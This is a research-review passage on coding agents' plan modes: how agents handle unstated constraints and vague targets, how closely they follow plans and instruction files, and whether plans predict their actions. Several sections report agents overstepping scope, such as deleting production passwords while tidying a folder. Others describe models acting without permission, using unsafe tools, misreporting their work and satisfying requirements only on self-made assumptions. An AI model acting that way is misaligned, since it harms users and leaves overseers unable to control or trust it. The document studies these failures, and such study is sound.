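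The zero result is less damning than it looks, because the agents were judged on constraints nobody had stated. The tasks also included tools that broke those constraints, so an agent could comply only by being unusually cautious or lucky. But a user who leaves out a constraint puts her agent in the same position, and she can't tell from the finished task that anything went wrong.

Unstated limits matter most when a mistake is hard to undo. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 kinds of operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. For each task, they kept the environment and the right action fixed and varied only the wording of the request, in 32 versions. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and how much harm a mistake could do. They tested five combinations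 of agent (Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode) and model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek-v4), without requiring confirmation for any action.

In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, it acted on the wrong object or went further than necessary. These runs make up 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination.

How precisely the request named the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted did what the user intended and nothing more. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 8.6% did. Unclear wording about the action mattered less. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). So if the login plan includes creating a table, it is worth naming the exact database.

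These rates probably don't apply to a developer using plan mode, who would see the target before the agent acted on it. The models are also small or old by current standards, some of the services were simulated, and the scoring accepted only one safe action per task, even where another might have been defensible.

The developer in the login example can also leave the scope of the whole job unstated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which stating the scope cut the share of runs where Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, overstepped from 17.1% to zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 15.8% to 3.9%. In a typical case of overstepping, an agent asked to tidy a folder also deletes the only copy of some production passwords.

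Qu and colleagues chose the pilot's tasks by hand and say that it gives an upper bound on the effect. When they varied four other features of the tasks, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. In a sample that a person re-checked, about a quarter of the runs flagged by their automatic rules were fine. The pilot therefore supports adding a sentence about scope, which takes very little effort, but it doesn't show how much that sentence will help on an ordinary task.

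*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, ran 10,000 harmless tasks on four agents with five models, including Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of them. That rate doesn't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the test software steered its runs towards the situations that most often caused trouble and added pressure to the prompts. It also counted any file created or deleted without a request as overstepping, even if the user would have welcomed the change.

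The two overstepping studies differ on which agent is the most careful. OpenHands, an open-source agent, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in the first study and in 22.6% to 57.2% in the second. The studies had different setups and counted overstepping differently, so neither ranking is a good basis for choosing an agent.

None of this research measures how often an agent's choice matches the user's preference about something like an error message, so the 0.8 in the arithmetic is still a guess.

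Agents can also reopen a decision that the text has settled. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that think of an option that meets a requirement, then choose one that meets it only under assumptions they have made themselves. In its example, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash considers applying new data only to the fields that failed, as the task requires, but does something else to preserve an error, though nothing in the task calls for that. For the login limit, an agent might think of a way to count simultaneous attempts correctly, then use a simpler one because it assumes nobody will send two at once, even though an attacker would.

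### Asking the user first

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask, and questions are most useful before there is any code to change. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach in a setup much like a plan mode, using 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client for as long as it likes, but must then build the software without further contact.

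Without questions, GPT-5.6 Luna produced software that passed every test on 6% of the jobs. That rose to 49% with questions and 75% with the complete requirements from the start. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. For both models, questions closed more than half of the gap between working with missing information and having the complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, reached 67% with questions.

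Li and colleagues made it easier than usual for agents to ask questions. They told the agents to clarify important details, and the client was another model that had the complete requirements, with a third model checking its replies. A real client often hasn't decided on those details yet. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came up later, and with an agent in plan mode, that could be after the client has approved the plan.

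Without such instructions, an agent has to notice that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that models had difficulty telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, although their results improved by up to 74% when they interacted with the user. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the share of runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% with DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% with Claude Code and Haiku 4.5. Agents asked more as the target became vaguer, but they didn't reliably ask more when the purpose was vaguer or the danger greater. Ji and colleagues think this is because an unclear target comes with a list of candidates to ask about, whereas a vague purpose gives the agent nothing specific to ask.

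The harness also affects how often a model asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because OpenAI's harness gives the model a dedicated tool for asking.

Asking questions helps agents least when constraints are missing. Huang and colleagues estimated that answers to the agents' questions would have raised the share of fully successful runs by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when constraints were missing. The login developer can probably rely on the agent to ask which of two tables it should clear, but she shouldn't rely on it to ask whether administrators are exempt.

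According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analysed 700 underspecified software tasks, excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, and irrelevant answers clutter the agent's context. Instead of asking, the agent can mark unresolved points in the plan with a label such as "needs clarification", an approach that nine of the 15 practitioners in the EPIC study strongly agreed with. The developer can then see the gap while reviewing and decide whether to address it in the plan, but only if the agent has recognised it as a gap.

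She could find gaps that neither of them has noticed by having two agents carry out the same plan separately and comparing the results. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* defines a good specification as one clear enough that independent implementations behave the same way. If one version of the login limit loses its counts when the server restarts and the other doesn't, the plan has left the storage open. This method requires a second run, and somebody has to think of restarting the server. Two runs of the same model may also make the same default choice, such as not exempting administrators, and the comparison won't reveal that the plan left it open.

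## The plan as an instruction: how closely agents follow it

Step 4 of the login plan is an explicit instruction to test that a sixth attempt within fifteen minutes fails, but the agent may still skip it. Most products don't check the agent's actions against the plan, so the agent writes the test only if the model acts on text it read some time earlier.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of plan compliance. It analyses 21,120 runs in which SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, tried to fix real bugs from two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. SWE-agent used four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Mistral AI's Devstral-small, a small coding model. Each model attempted each of 528 bugs ten times, three times with a standard plan and once with each of seven variations.

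SWE-agent puts the standard plan in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that the agent's makers give the model. The plan has four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the application code.
4. Validation: rerun that test and write others to check the fix.

A program sorted the agent's actions into these phases. For example, it counted reading a file as navigation, and creating a new test as reproduction before the first edit to the application and as validation afterwards. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and all three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly.

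### How the score works

Liu and colleagues measure whether the agent covered the planned phases, kept them in order and added nothing else:

coverage = planned phases that appear in the trajectory ÷ phases in the plan

order = largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order ÷ phases in the plan

fidelity = phases in the plan ÷ all different phases found in the plan or the trajectory

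plan compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Every score lies between 0 and 1. The overall score is a geometric mean, so one poor result lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

In one example, the agent reads some files, edits the code and submits. It skips two of the plan's four phases, reproduction and validation, so its coverage is 2/4 = 0.5. Only two of the four phases appear in the planned order, so its score for order is also 0.5. It added nothing to the plan, so its fidelity is 1. The overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

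In another, the agent starts writing a test before looking at the code. Reproduction first appears at step 1, navigation at step 5, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1, and fidelity is also 1. The largest set of phases in the planned order is reproduction, patching and validation, so the order score is 3/4 = 0.75. The overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91, but neither agent fixed its bug.

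The formula penalizes omissions more than disorder. An agent that skips one phase loses points for both coverage and order and scores about 0.83. An agent that completes every phase in order but also runs the project's existing tests, which is outside the plan, scores about 0.93. Returning to an earlier phase does not lower the score.

The score measures only what kind of work the agent did. A useless test counts as validation, and an edit to the wrong file counts as a patch. If someone scored the login task this way, an agent could get a perfect 1 without touching any of the four files the developer approved.

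### Compliance and success

The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small almost always followed the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often went straight from reading to editing on easy bugs but kept closer to the plan on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing, with an average fidelity of 0.99, but often skipped phases or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 generally had the lowest compliance.

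Some of these departures were sensible. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran the project's existing tests, which can reveal that a fix has broken something else, but doing so lowered their scores under the formula. Liu and colleagues conclude that the standard plan is incomplete. They also advise against trying to maximise compliance, since an agent may have good reason to adapt a plan.

Plan compliance correlates with success for only some models. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely on the bugs they fixed than on those they didn't, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001 and p = 0.032). DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini tended to comply more on the bugs it failed to fix, though this could also be chance (p = 0.285). This is probably because GPT-5 mini follows the plan on hard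 bugs, which it fails to fix more often. Difficulty could also make compliance and success rise together, if easy bugs are simpler both to fix and to work through in order.

Removing the plan is a better test of whether it helps, and all four models fixed fewer bugs without it. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did only slightly worse, because they went through most of the same phases unprompted. The DeepSeek models, which had followed the plan least, mostly just read and edited, and their results dropped more. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that even a half-followed plan keeps a model from settling on a fix too early.

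### An incomplete plan can be worse than none

The other variations each changed one thing about the plan:

| Variation | Effect on bugs fixed |
| --- | --- |
| Reproduction removed | Clear falls for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini; a larger one for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Validation removed | A large fall for GPT-5 mini; a slight one for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Small falls for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini; a larger one for DeepSeek-V3 |
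| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Almost no change for DeepSeek-V3; moderate falls for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More bugs fixed by all four models |

DeepSeek-R1's results reveal little about planning. When Liu and colleagues removed reproduction from the plan, the model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, and the run ended after repeated errors. The seemingly harmless summary step led to the same failure in 413 cases.

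Liu and colleagues' most surprising finding is that a plan with one phase missing was worse than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini usually write a test that reproduces the bug without being asked, but they did so less consistently with a plan that listed every phase except reproduction than with no plan. They apparently followed the omission and skipped a step that had been helping them. Models that don't usually write such a test had no default behavior to make up for the missing phase.

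If the same holds for task plans, a developer who approves a login plan without step 4 could get no test, even though the agent would have written one if she had only asked for a login limit. It may help to check any short plan for steps the agent would normally take but the plan leaves out.

A complete plan can also make an agent fail. Without the plan, the models fixed some bugs they had failed to fix with it: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of this was luck, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Liu and colleagues therefore looked only at bugs with the same result in all three runs of the standard plan, which left 4, 16, 4 and 7 respectively. In these cases, the plan had led the model to write an incorrect reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the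 model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. It may have managed this because it had seen the fix in its training data, a known problem with SWE-bench Verified.

When a plan moves a phase, an agent may still work in its usual order. The reordered plan was navigation, patch, reproduction, validation. An agent that ignores the change still has three of the four phases in sequence, which gives an order score of 0.75. Devstral-small averaged 0.75 on the bugs it fixed and 0.71 on the others. With the standard order and regular reminders, it scored 0.99 and 0.97. It therefore seemed to follow the standard plan largely because that plan matched what it does anyway.

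### Reminders and harder bugs

In the reminder setting, the harness put the standard plan back into the conversation every five steps. The table shows the average scores for bugs the model fixed (before the slash) and bugs it didn't fix (after the slash).

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Plan compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
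| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

DeepSeek-R1's perfect fidelity is no achievement, because an agent that covers barely a quarter of the plan has little opportunity to add to it.

Reminders raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. The other three models scored about the same as before but also fixed more bugs. According to Liu and colleagues, the reminders kept agents from getting sidetracked, for example by exploring unrelated directories. The compliance score doesn't reflect that improvement because it counts reading any file as navigation, whether or not the file is relevant. A developer using a plan mode could try something similar by asking the agent to reread the plan file after each step.

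On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average across all the plan settings. The agents gave up early on reproducing the bug and relied on existing tests to check their fixes. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort on repeated reading and editing and often never reached validation. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the bugs are harder and the models are less likely to have seen them in training, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations. It also covers only 31 bugs. The models could fix so few that Liu and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had fixed with the standard plan.

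### Why agents leave the plan

Liu and colleagues offer several causes, which they call speculation, though some of their experiments bear on them.

One influence on how closely an agent follows a plan is the workflow its model learned in training. A model trained by fixing thousands of bugs already has a routine, which competes with the written plan. Two results support this explanation. Without a plan, each model fell back on a recognisable routine of its own, and Devstral-small did not change the order of its steps.

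Another explanation is a crowded context, in which the model gives the plan less attention because so much other material has been added since. The benefit of reminders fits this explanation. In a passage from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), quoted by the LessWrong user generichousewife b, OpenAI describes a similar weakness in its own models, which were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training for this ability produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts". The passage doesn't explain what the training involved.

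Agents also choose each step mostly in response to the last result. When the plan told DeepSeek-V3 to run the existing tests first, the tests' long output seems to have led the model to fix the test environment instead of looking for the bug. A crowded context can have much the same effect, and reminding the agent of the plan would help in either case, because the reminder puts the plan in the most recent text. Separating the two causes would require comparing agents with equally long contexts but different recent events.

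These results may not fully apply to approved plans. SWE-agent's developers wrote the plan, which had the same four phases for every bug, and no user read or approved it. A plan-mode agent writes its own plan after reading the code, so the plan probably fits its habits better, and the agent may follow it more closely. If so, the agent would be least likely to follow the lines a user adds or reorders. The four models tested were also small or old by late 2026.

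### Instructions in project files

Studies of other kinds of written instructions include some newer models. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* reports that agents' average compliance with project files such as CLAUDE.md was 59.8% across 2,053 instructions. Few individual instructions had a compliance rate near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit where they applied, and 37.3% in none.

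Small samples account for part of this split. The median instruction applied to only three commits, and about a quarter applied to just one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. But even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86.2% were either always followed or never followed. An agent that has ignored an instruction will probably keep ignoring it, even if it follows the neighbouring ones.

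The measurements are rough. The researchers had a model write a small program to check each instruction, and when they inspected 94 of these programs, only 67 (71.3%) checked the right thing. Some of the faulty ones required an example from the file as if it were the rule. Many others reported compliance when they found nothing to check, although the researchers tried to filter out such cases. An agent may also appear to follow an instruction when it would have done the same without it.

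The programs could inspect only the contents of a commit. "Run the linter" is a clear instruction, but the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it, so the study leaves out most instructions of that type. The same limit applies to plan steps such as running the existing tests before making any edits.

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei et al., 2026) gets around this by examining the agent's trajectory as well as its code. The benchmark has 358 bug fixes and similar tasks from real projects, each with a list of constraints, such as which files the agent may edit, whether it must reproduce the bug before patching, and what it must report at the end. A model generated the constraints from patterns in real developers' requests. Five engineers checked a sample and judged 94% of the constraints in it feasible and 96% realistic.

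The best of the 19 combinations of model and agent software was Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, an open-source coding agent. It met 70.1% of individual constraints but satisfied all of a task's constraints on only 19.0% of tasks. It completed 43.6% of tasks, so on at least 24.6% it produced a working result that broke at least one constraint. A developer who checks only whether the code works would accept those results.

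Tasks have 9.6 checks on average, and 69.0% of checks pass. If failures were independent, only about 3% of tasks would have none. The actual figure is 19.0%, which suggests that failures cluster in certain tasks, although tasks with few checks also raise it. The strict score is also slightly unfair, because a task counts as a failure even when the agent rightly sacrifices a constraint for one that takes priority.

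Agents more often followed constraints that forbid something than constraints on how to work. On average, they met 66.6% of limits on what to modify, 56.6% of testing requirements, 50.1% of workflow requirements and 41.0% of reporting requirements. An agent can obey "don't edit this file" by leaving the file alone, but to report every command it ran, it must remember the instruction until the end.

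Agents again had difficulty with order. They satisfied 46.7% of the requirements to do one thing and then another, compared with 58.1% of the requirements to do several things without a set order. The true figure for ordered requirements may be lower, because the model that judged these cases sometimes accepted steps in the wrong order when human reviewers didn't.

Zhu and colleagues also had a model classify 20,726 failures by cause. It attributed 38.2% to the agent not noticing the constraint, 21.9% to the agent giving it a low priority, and only 5.2% to lack of ability. These labels are guesses from the written record, but they fit Liu and colleagues' view that agents lose track of instructions they could carry out.

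Results also depend on the harness. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 58.5% of all checks in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, while Qwen-3.5-Flash scored 14.1 percentage points higher in Cline. A team that moves to another product should check its agent's reliability again, even if it keeps the same model.

### Following an instruction that is wrong

The problem so far has been agents that don't follow instructions, but Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found the opposite with two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for messages with `print` when every module used the logging system. They then asked the agents to add a feature, without mentioning conventions.

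The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the two in 79 of 80 final replies but followed the file anyway, while Codex mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how models rank their inputs. Developers train models to prioritize instructions from the system prompt and the user over tool output, so that malicious text on a web page can't take control. Agent software delivers the instruction file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool, so the model gives the outdated line priority over the code that contradicts it.

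Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file reversed the result. The sentence told agents to follow the existing code if documentation and code disagree, and to report the inconsistencies. With it, 91.4% of choices matched the code, no agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs, up from 89.4%. The stale file hadn't changed, which supports the explanation. However, the experiment covers only small projects and single unattended runs.

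This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that agents often followed their habits instead of the plan. The models are newer, but the instructions also differ in kind. In a short task, an agent can follow an instruction to use `print` in one edit, only a few steps after reading it. To reproduce a bug before patching it, the agent must delay an edit it may be ready to make. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* fits this reading, since agents followed 63.6% of instructions about implementation details and 49.2% of those about testing.

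An approved plan can turn out to be wrong within minutes, for instance when it calls for editing `config.py` and the agent discovers that a script regenerates that file. If the agent treats the plan as Xu and Wu's agents treated the instruction file, it will make the edit anyway and at best mention the problem in its report. A line such as "if the code contradicts this plan, stop and tell me" might prevent that, but Xu and Wu tested a similar sentence for documentation, not for plans.

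How closely a model follows a plan may also depend on how the plan reaches it. Kiro sends the plan as a new prompt, which the model should treat as an instruction from the user. Claude Code sends it as a tool result with a note that the user approved it. Models learn to give tool results lower priority than user instructions, but nobody seems to have tested whether they follow plans less closely when the plans arrive as tool results.

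### Frontier models that exceed their instructions

The newest models raise a different concern because they sometimes finish what the user asked for and then keep going. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed some of its failures. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's training and starting to monitor whole trajectories.

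In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

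The press reports give no rates, so it's unclear from them how often ordinary users would have met these problems. But the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, has shown a similar weakness. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model, running without OpenAI's usual safeguards, sometimes went beyond the scope stated in its prompt. In some of these cases, it had recognised that the action was out of scope.

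Misreporting is a particular problem for developers who rely on a plan. If they read the agent's summary instead of the code, the four reported steps will match the four planned ones even if the agent never wrote the test.

Jain links the scope problem to progress on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in this respect, and that Jain finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. In the login task, a persistent agent is more likely to finish step 4. But if the new limit locks its test account on the staging server, its persistence may also lead it to reset the counters there without the developer's approval.

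## The plan as a forecast: whether it predicts what the agent does

A developer who approves the login plan and leaves the agent alone for an hour expects to come back to four changed files, a limit of five attempts and a test. How reliable that expectation is depends on the plan's predictive faithfulness, which is how well someone who has read the plan can predict what the agent will do. The less of the code she reads, the more she depends on it, and one of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed looked only at the plan.

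### Prediction without obedience, and the reverse

A plan can predict an agent's behaviour without influencing it. An agent asked to limit login attempts might edit the login handler, write a small module, add two settings and test the result even without a plan, because that is the standard approach. A plan listing those four steps would predict the work perfectly, but deleting it would change nothing. A plan is causally faithful only if its text is part of the reason the agent acts as it does. A developer will notice the difference when she edits the plan, because an agent that matched earlier plans only because it was following standard practice may ignore the line she adds.

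The plan's text can also change the agent's behaviour in ways few readers would foresee. When Liu and colleagues left the reproduction step out of a plan, two models became less likely to do that step, which they usually did unprompted.

An agent can comply with a goal-level plan such as "stop attackers from guessing passwords" in so many ways that a reader can't tell which to expect. A reader can also correctly predict that an agent will depart from its plan. For example, a developer who knows that a script regenerates `config.py` can read a plan to edit that file and predict that the agent will end up editing `settings.yaml` instead.

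A plan can accurately predict what the agent does and still be bad. If the service runs on three servers and the plan puts the counters in each server's memory, the agent may build exactly that, and an attacker gets up to fifteen attempts instead of the five the developer wanted.

### Comparing planned files with changed files

The easiest check is to compare the files a plan names with the files the agent changed. Some designs make this simple. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) writes plans with separate headings for files to modify and files to create. In *Harness Handbook* (2026), the planner lists the files it will modify, add or remove, and the system compares this list with the actual changes. A renamed file counts as one removal and one addition.

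Two fractions describe the match:

file coverage = planned files that the agent changed ÷ planned files

unannounced share = changed files that the plan does not name ÷ changed files

Suppose the login task ends like this:

| File | In the plan | Changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `auth/login.py` | Yes | Yes |
| `auth/rate_limit.py` | Yes | Yes |
| `config.py` | Yes | Yes |
| `tests/test_login.py` | Yes | No |
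| `tests/test_rate_limit.py` | No | Yes |
| `auth/mobile_login.py` | No | Yes |
| `migrations/login_attempts.py` | No | Yes |

The agent changed three of the four planned files, so coverage is 3/4. Three of the six files it changed were unannounced, so the unannounced share is 1/2. The developer needs both numbers, because an agent could get perfect coverage by rewriting every file in the project, or have no unannounced changes by changing only one planned file. Comparing only the number of files, six against four, is even less informative. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), which compares the size of agents' changes with the size of reference solutions, warns that equal counts don't mean the same files or the same design.

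The fractions make this plan look worse than it was. The agent wrote the promised test but put it in a new file, so the plan loses a point on both measures. If the developer treats the two test files as one, coverage rises to 4/4 and the unannounced share falls to 2/6. This may be common, since most of the agents' extra edits in a pilot for *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) were to test files. The other two unannounced changes came from gaps in the plan. The agent created a database table because the plan didn't specify where to keep the counters, and it fixed the mobile login, which the plan had omitted.

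The fractions also miss a failure. The agent added the two settings to `config.py`, as planned, but then hard-coded five attempts and fifteen minutes in `auth/rate_limit.py`, so nothing reads the settings. File coverage gives full credit for `config.py`, and the developer may find out only when she raises the limit to ten there and the service still refuses the sixth attempt.

Finer measures exist for other purposes. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) compares an agent's change with a reference solution by file, then by location in the file, then by exact text. A plan would have to be close to code to be scored that way. A rubric in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) suits ordinary plans better because it covers features that differ from the plan, are missing or were never planned. It would count the unused settings as a mismatch and the mobile login as unplanned. But a person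 or another model has to read the code to apply it, which is the work the plan was supposed to save.

### Having readers predict

A stronger test has readers predict what the agent will do before they see it. Two readers get the developer's request and the project's code, and one also gets the plan. Both answer the same questions, such as whether the agent will add a new module or keep the counters in the database. If the plan helps, the reader who has it should be right more often.

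Researchers who study explanations call this forward simulation, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a study of such predictions, used both people and language models as the readers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply a formula that fits plans with a change of labels:

gain = (accuracy with the plan − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

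Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions about the login task. The reader with only the request gets six right, and the reader with the plan gets eight. The gain is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so the plan removed half of the errors. A gain of 0 means the reader could have done as well without the plan, and a negative gain means she did worse with it. One question might be whether changing the value in `config.py` changes the limit, and the plan would hurt her there because step 3 suggests the wrong answer.

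Comparing a reader who has the plan with one who doesn't shows how much the plan predicts beyond what anyone could guess, such as that a login limit involves the login handler. To test the agent's forecast, both readers should also see the answers the developer gave during planning, including "five attempts" and "per account." A plan that repeats those answers reflects her wishes as much as it predicts the agent's behavior.

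The agent's own inconsistency also limits how well any plan can predict its actions. If the agent uses the database in six runs out of ten, no reader can predict that choice correctly more than 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues measured the equivalent limit for two models by having them answer the same questions repeatedly. Explanations from Qwen3-32B removed 35.6% of readers' errors, while knowing the model's most likely answer to every question would have removed 77.8%. Randomness therefore explained only part of the errors that remained.

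### Altering the plan

Testing whether the plan causes the behaviour requires changing the plan and running the agent again. For example, an experimenter might add "keep the counters in the database" to the plan in ten of twenty runs. If nine of the ten runs with the line use the database and four of the ten without it do, the line raised the rate of database use by 50 percentage points. The added detail should be one that could reasonably go either way, since an agent that rejects a mistaken instruction is behaving well.

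*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes this kind of test for agents' reasoning. It replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from there, letting every later step change. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of such a change more finely on short problems, as the drop in the original answer's probability. That measure is hard to apply to a coding task because the agent produces hundreds of lines of code that could differ in harmless ways.

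Written text can redirect a model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted one sentence into a model's reasoning, stating that a different move on a grid was correct. In the 201 cases where the inserted move differed from the one the model had originally made, the model switched every time if it had been less than 70% sure of its choice at that point. When it had been at least 95% sure, it switched in 62.5% of cases. However, the inserted sentence came directly before the decision, while a plan may be hundreds of steps back.

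A robotics experiment suggests that a plan is likely to matter more when the situation doesn't already determine the choice. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) trained a robot's planner on pairs of demonstrations that showed the same scene with opposite choices, so the scene no longer revealed the choice. The plan then had much more influence on what the robot did. These plans were internal codes, not text, but the same may be true of programming. If every other counter in a project is in one database table, the agent can tell from the code where a new one goes. The plan would matter more where the code gives no hint.

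### Tests of agents' own plans

No published study seems to have tested whether the plans that users approve in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI or Kiro predict what the agent then does. Some of the data needed for such a test is public. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 GitHub projects and found 85 plan files in the folders where Cursor and Claude Code keep plans. Of these, 46 have a section on files and locations, so anyone who could match them with the code changes that followed could calculate the two fractions. But repository records don't show whether an agent used a given plan, and 66 of the 85 files come from a single project.

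*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test. A model wrote a plan for a task, then did the task in the ordinary agent loop with the plan in its context. A program removed plan lines that described no action and matched the remaining steps to the trajectory. A run passed only if every step appeared in the planned order, though extra actions in between were allowed.

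DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed its own plan in 25.4% of runs on 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.5% for Qwen3.6-35B and 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B. The 22–45% range in the paper's abstract covers this benchmark and two others but excludes Gemma's figure. The rates were higher on a set of web-browsing tasks, from 42% to 68%.

These figures probably understate how much a reader could have learned from the plans. A run that completes four of five steps counts as a failure, although the plan predicted most of it. The matching is also unreliable. On 100 runs from a simulated household game, the program agreed with two human judges at 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two judges agreed with each other at only 0.35. If people who have both the plan and the full record can't settle whether the agent followed it, there may be no clear answer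 for plans in ordinary prose. The test also doesn't penalize extra actions, so it would miss the mobile login and the new table.

Oota and colleagues had software hand out the steps, much as the older scaffolds did, which guaranteed the right order. In the household game, agents given a fixed plan still completed 86% to 93% of its steps within their budget of actions, and completed the whole plan on 54% to 73% of tasks. When the software let the model revise the plan after each step, the completion rate was 100%. That figure may mean little for a user, because a plan that keeps changing to fit events will match them in the end.

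Here too, plan quality had little relation to success. A model graded the plans from 0 to 3, and its grades were almost unrelated to success in the household game, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. DeepSeek's plans for the ordinary loop scored 2.84, but it succeeded on only 48% of the tasks.

### The Goal-Plan-Action framework

The plan grades follow a scheme from Snowflake's *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which sorts agents' failures by where they arise among the goal, the plan and the actions. Plan Quality measures whether the plan suits the goal, and Plan Adherence measures whether the agent's actions match each step of the plan. An agent can score high on adherence while carrying out a plan that doesn't solve the user's problem. A separate model instance, prompted only for that metric, gives each score from 0 to 3 after reading the trajectory.

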